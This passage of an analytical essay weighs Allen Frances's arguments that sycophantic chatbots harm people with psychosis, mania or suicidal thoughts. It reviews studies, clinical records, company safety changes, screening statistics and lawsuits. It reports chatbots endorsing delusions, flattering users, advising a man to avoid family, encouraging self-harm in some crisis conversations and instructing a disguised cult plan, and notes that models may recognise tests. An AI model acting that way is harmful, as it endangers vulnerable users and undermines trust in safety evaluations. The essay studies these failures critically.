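Frances and Ramos misdescribed two of these cases. They wrote that the chatbot had "agreed" with the student that he was a burden on society, but the CBS News report they cite describes a threatening message from Google's chatbot. The shorter version omits the case. They also presented the threat against the Queen as a stress test, but it was real, and police arrested the man in the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021. This error weakens their argument because the case is one of their clearest examples of a chatbot endorsing a dangerous plan.

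Other cases are harder to classify as validation. A Florida mother's lawsuit over her teenage son's suicide alleges sexual and emotional abuse within an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Role-play and attachment may matter more in that case than agreement. A chatbot did more than agree with the man who came to believe that he lived in a simulated world. It instructed him to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family, and he did.

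### Tests and chat logs

Controlled tests avoid selective reporting. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025 with 79 messages expressing psychotic symptoms and 79 similar messages without them. Two raters scored each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. All three versions often gave less than completely appropriate replies to the psychotic messages.

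Psychiatric News reports that the free version's odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher with psychotic messages than with the others, while PsyPost reports that they were almost 26 times higher. Both figures indicate a large difference, but they don't mean that bad replies were 26 or 43 times as common. The ratings measure appropriateness in general, so a chatbot could score badly for overlooking a symptom as well as for endorsing it.

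Single messages cannot show whether a chatbot gives in to a user over time. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) simulated longer conversations in which delusions escalated. In one, a model refused to act as the user's soulmate, recognised a veiled reference to self-harm and kept directing the user to emergency help. But every model did poorly when a user disguised plans for a cult as questions about starting a commune, and one gave clear instructions. That is less sycophancy than a failure to recognise danger.

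Moore and colleagues provide the best evidence from real conversations. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. They give the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which good therapists also do. A more informative figure is the 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to users or their ideas.

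Moore and colleagues also found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the users' feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The paper gives two different figures, a third and a sixth, for how often the chatbots encouraged users when they expressed violent thoughts.

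In these logs, chatbots do endorse delusions and sometimes respond dangerously in a crisis. The logs can't show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also didn't include contented users for comparison, so ordinary conversations with GPT-4o might contain nearly as much flattery and do little damage.

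### Evidence from patient records

In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues started with psychiatric patients rather than with bad chatbot conversations. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The notes mentioned chatbots for 126 patients and were compatible with harm for 38 of them. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Mania was the main problem in fewer than five, so the evidence on mania still comes largely from individual cases.

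Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. They may also have been more likely to record a harmful conversation than a useful one. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common harm is, or of what share of patients' chatbot use is harmful.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. In 18 cases, they judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. The chatbot seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

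Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Screening users for a known diagnosis would therefore probably miss many of those at risk. Bergson and colleagues note that clinicians documented 24 of the cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But chatbot use was growing quickly, so most cases would probably be recent whatever the model.

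### Whether chatbots cause the harm

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin put that at 560,000 people. OpenAI also found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of users, more than a million people. These are automated estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT, and they do not show that it caused the distress.

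With so many users, coincidence alone would produce many alarming cases. Schizophrenia affects about one person in 300 worldwide. At that rate, more than 2.5 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time would have had it, and some would have become worse in any given week with or without ChatGPT. Coincidence can explain why a man was using a chatbot when he became ill, but not why it told him to avoid his medication during a manic episode.

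Illness may also lead people to chatbots. Mania makes people talkative and sleepless, and psychosis often isolates them. In the cases described by Pierre and colleagues and by Shah and Morrin, sleep loss or drug use came before the most intense conversations. This is a strong objection to the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, but a weaker one to Frances's fifth step, which requires only that validation make ill people worse. Someone who turns to a chatbot because of a delusion can still become more convinced of it.

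The popular term "AI psychosis" blurs these two claims. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) instead uses "AI-associated psychosis", which does not imply a cause. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions", because the reported cases mostly involve false beliefs rather than other signs of psychosis. Neither term is an established diagnosis. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even worsen it. To find out, researchers would need to follow patients over time and compare their symptoms with their chat logs.

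The Danish researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness, nearly as many as the 38 with signs of harm. Telling every severely ill person to avoid chatbots would therefore deprive some of them of help. Østergaard, who accepts that his study does not prove causation, still considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and urges caution. That advice is reasonable on the present evidence, because a delusion that a chatbot has strengthened may put someone in hospital, while most of the benefits are available elsewhere, if less conveniently.

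## Whether companies can and will make chatbots safer

Finally, Frances predicts that companies will not give up profitable sycophancy unless lawsuits, publicity or law force them to. Their conduct since August 2025 partly tests this prediction. But inaction is weak evidence of a company's motives if nobody knows how to solve the problem, so it also matters what is technically possible.

### What Frances wants companies to do

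Writing in Psychiatric Times in October 2025, Frances, Reynolds and Alexopoulos asked companies to rank truthfulness above engagement and let chatbots admit uncertainty. They also asked for reality testing for people with dangerous thoughts, safety tests before release and full reporting of harms. Frances and Ramos had already proposed screening out the users most vulnerable to sycophancy. On 9 September, Psychiatric Times (2025) published a narrower proposal that eating disorder specialists do the human part of the training for chatbots that serve their patients. This would directly affect preference training, since specialists would presumably mark down a reply that endorsed a starvation diet, even if the patient liked it.

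In Psychiatric Times, Frances and Ramos modeled their proposals for testing and reporting on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug makers must run trials before selling a drug and watch for side effects afterwards. But a company may change its chatbot many times a year, while an approved drug stays the same. Frances and Ramos complained that the FDA's optional process for certifying chatbots is so slow that products are obsolete by the time they pass. A workable rule would have to cover every significant update, with tests that take days rather than years.

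Five days after joining a call for a regulatory agency, Frances wrote in the British Journal that AI is "probably impossible to regulate". He seems to have meant politically impossible, since he added that governments could easily slow the industry by taxing data centres if they had the will. He was still recommending a remedy he didn't expect anyone to adopt, which helps explain why he came to rely on the courts.

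### Whether training can remove sycophancy

Early research showed that retraining can reduce sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google generated examples in which an invented user gives an opinion about a claim, but the right answer doesn't depend on that opinion. After brief training on these examples, their models followed users' views less often. Angel, who cited this work to Frances in *Psychiatric Times*, put the reduction at 10% to 100% and said that models taught to disagree on some topics also do so on others. He also said that no method eliminates sycophancy, so the upper figure can only describe particular tests.

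Wei and colleagues left out claims that the model could not judge correctly. Delusions are often claims of this kind. A model can use its training data to check that the moon landing happened, but it has no way to check whether a woman's neighbours are watching her. Besides being trained to defend facts, it would need examples of how to answer a frightening belief that it can't check, and clinicians are the obvious people to write them.

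Angel guessed, without giving a breakdown, that making a commercial chatbot safe and effective would take at least 100 engineers, researchers and clinicians and more than $100 million. Even ten times that amount would be 0.2% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in 2025. If companies hold back, it is more likely because they fear losing users than because of the cost.

Frances's remark about the "very fine line" between empathy and sycophancy has some experimental support. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic...* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford retrained five models to reply more warmly. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and endorsed users' false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Models that the team retrained to be cold did not deteriorate in this way, which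 suggests that the cause was warmth rather than retraining in general.

A sad person with a false belief is close to the patient Frances worries about. A company that trains a chatbot only for warmth will probably get some sycophancy too. Also training it to hold its ground, as good therapists learn to do, might prevent this, but the team did not try that with the warm models.

Specialised therapy chatbots are another option. Angel said that two of them, Limbic and Therabot, had shown benefits similar to those of human therapists for anxiety, depression and eating concerns, and that such products can pass a user to a clinician. They don't help people who confide in ChatGPT instead. Frances and Ramos also doubted that small firms could compete with the fluency of the big companies' chatbots.

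### Finding the users at risk

When a condition is rare, even an accurate screening tool can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be 700 people in a million. Suppose a detector flags 90% of those people (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 630 of the 700, along with about 10,000 users who show no such signs.

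| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No such signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 6% of the flags are right. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, about 41% of healthy users would get at least one false flag within a year. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make 39% of the flags right, so most would still be wrong. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI makes the same comparison with tests for rare diseases and accepts some false alarms to find enough of the people at risk.

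The harm from a false flag depends on what the company does next. If it shut flagged people out, as Frances and Ramos's idea of filtering implies, it would exclude about 16 healthy people for every ill one. If it only made the replies more careful, a mistake would do little harm. OpenAI took the second approach in September 2025, when it began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

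In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. They address one of the weaknesses Dohnány and colleagues identified, which is that a user can escape a chatbot's objections by starting a new conversation. OpenAI reports in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or mania on their own. They also require the company to keep sensitive information for a time.

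OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked everyday replies with and without the notes. This counts against Frances's assumption that safety must make a chatbot less attractive. A safeguard that acts only in rare conversations may barely affect a chatbot's popularity, whereas making the chatbot less flattering to everyone might make it much less popular.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

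OpenAI's main changes began on 4 August 2025. The company conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced reminders to take breaks and said that it had changed how it used feedback after an April update made the model flatter users. It had also consulted more than 90 physicians, including psychiatrists. When Frances and his co-authors complained in October that tech companies had not sought advice from mental health professionals, this was no longer true of OpenAI.

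GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model that August. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. More than 170 clinicians helped with an update in October, some by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. In difficult conversations, clinicians found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, 92% of its replies met the company's standard, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5.

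The 27% figure is for a model that OpenAI had recently presented as less sycophantic, so reducing flattery had evidently not made it handle psychosis well. OpenAI tested conversations that were likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The company also set the standard itself, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges the fear, denies that anything can steal thoughts, offers calming exercises and suggests a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. Most of this fits clinical advice, though the flat denial may not. The reply also says "Let's keep talking" and ends with a question. Inviting more conversation may comfort someone who is frightened and alone, but it would also help keep a manic person awake.

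Users' attachment to GPT-4o supports Frances's view that a safer product is less attractive. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's reputation for pleasing people. OpenAI scheduled the model's final retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026. Days before that date, some users were already building replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

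OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had also used the protesters' feedback to improve the personality of later models, and had given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So OpenAI gave up its most notorious sycophantic model only once few people still used it and some of its appeal had been built into the replacements. Ibrahim and colleagues' findings suggest that the warmth controls need testing for sycophancy.

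More recent results do not show steady progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a document of safety findings published for new models, Anthropic reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely corrected them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own app gives the model. Businesses that build products on the same model write their own instructions, so their users may not get the correction. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's safety results as mixed compared with Mythos 5's, and it found Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor on user wellbeing.

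OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* explains that the company now runs its mental health tests with the model at its lowest reasoning setting, because most people use it that way. This makes the tests more realistic, but good scores are still limited evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. The same caution applies to tests with simulated patients.

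Outside tests tend to lag behind the products. Shen and colleagues' results date from August 2025, and newer Claude models have since replaced the Claude 4.6 Opus that the Meta researchers tested. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* mentions academic findings that chatbots such as Claude may struggle with questions that suggest an intermediate risk of suicide. Such questions are harder to handle than open threats, and a company that tested mainly obvious emergencies could miss the weakness.

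### Pressure, law or choice

The order of events mostly fits Frances's prediction. OpenAI's August concessions followed months of alarming press coverage. On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide, and within a week it announced a 120-day programme of safety work. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats that November, after several families sued. In Psychiatric Times' *AI in 2025* (2025), Frances acknowledged that companies had begun to improve their safeguards under pressure from publicity and lawsuits, but he still considered the safeguards grossly inadequate.

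But publicity and the threat of litigation have been constant since mid-2025, so the timing of companies' changes cannot show what they would have done without that pressure. Users' complaints made OpenAI withdraw its flattering April 2025 update before these families sued. Users can therefore push companies away from crude flattery, though they can also reward a subtler kind. Companies may also choose to make chatbots safer for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes the company's efforts to reduce sycophancy, and Frances conceded in October 2025 that selling a chatbot on its safety, as Volvo sold cars, might have some effect.

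Laws came after the first changes and require less than Frances wants. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users, and California has done the same since January 2026. California also lets injured users sue and, starting in July 2027, requires companies to report how often they refer people to crisis services. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, but its residents can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot. None of these laws requires a chatbot to stop endorsing delusions.

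Frances wrote in *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, March 2026) that President Trump had blocked all federal and local regulation of AI by executive order. That is wrong, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In December, Frances told Webb that many states and countries were trying to restrict children's use of chatbots.

Frances has the most faith in class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. In *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), he dismissed individual suits as a nuisance that rich companies can drag out and settle cheaply. The lawyer Dov Grunschlag told him that a class action requires substantially similar conduct towards everyone in the class. Companies would argue that each user's conversations and state of mind were different.

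Individual lawsuits have multiplied. By the end of 2025, there were at least ten against OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre told Frances in Psychiatric Times. They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. Character.AI's maker and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' claims, avoiding a verdict. A court has since brought some of the ChatGPT cases before one judge in California, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and lawyers told the court they would file more. Each plaintiff must still prove that ChatGPT caused the harm. The companies will probably argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that began independently, the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson told Frances.

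The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, attributes the harm in seven of the suits against OpenAI to a design that maximises engagement. Frances holds the same theory. A trial could test it because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which might provide the evidence of intent that his articles lack.

Frances's precedents are weaker than he suggests. In March 2026, juries found against Meta and YouTube over addictive design and against Meta over child safety. He called these victories over "Big AI", but both cases concerned social media. He also credits a class action with taming the tobacco industry, but the 1998 settlement resolved suits by state attorneys general. More than half of the fall in smoking that he attributes to this litigation had happened by then. The nearest parallel is a suit that Florida's attorney general filed against OpenAI in June 2026. *The lawsuits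 that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) described it as the boldest example of the tobacco strategy so far.

### Whether safety is the user's job

Two psychiatrists disagreed in 2026 about how much responsibility for safety should fall on users. In their report on the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother, Pierre and his colleagues had suggested teaching people more about how chatbots work. Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University objected that this shifts responsibility away from the makers. He argued that a chatbot's conversational form persuades even people who know better, and that companies encourage awe by advertising superhuman intelligence. He compared them to the gambling industry, which has drawn attention to problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

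Pierre replied that makers and users should share responsibility, as with tobacco and guns. He agreed that companies should make chatbots less sycophantic but doubted that they would, because the backlash against GPT-5 suggested that sycophancy makes chatbots popular even though it endangers some users. The woman's case supports Jutla on education, since she already understood the technology well. It also supports Pierre's view that users' circumstances matter, because she was sleepless and using stimulants.

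Frances blames the makers, but under his current advice clinicians and patients would do much of the work of reducing the risk. He told Webb that therapists should ask every patient how often and when they use a chatbot, what they discuss, what prompts them to use it and what comes of it. For hybrid therapy, he recommends joint instructions that tell the chatbot what to do and avoid with that patient, and he said writing them takes little time and no technical skill. He considers a supervised assistant much safer than a chatbot that a patient consults in secret, often at midnight. He thinks people with severe mental illness should not use chatbot therapists until the products are much safer.

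The advice to ask is sound and easy to follow. The instructions are less certain to work, and Frances cites no trial of them. A patient who becomes manic can delete them or open another chatbot. Instructions that mainly describe the patient could also make sycophancy worse, since the Meta researchers found that adding a user's profile made models agree inappropriately more often. Instructions on when to disagree and whom to contact would probably work better.

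Frances also told Webb that about a billion people need mental health care and only about a million clinicians are available. Most people who confide in a chatbot will therefore have no therapist to help them write instructions for it, and their safety will depend on how the company trained it.
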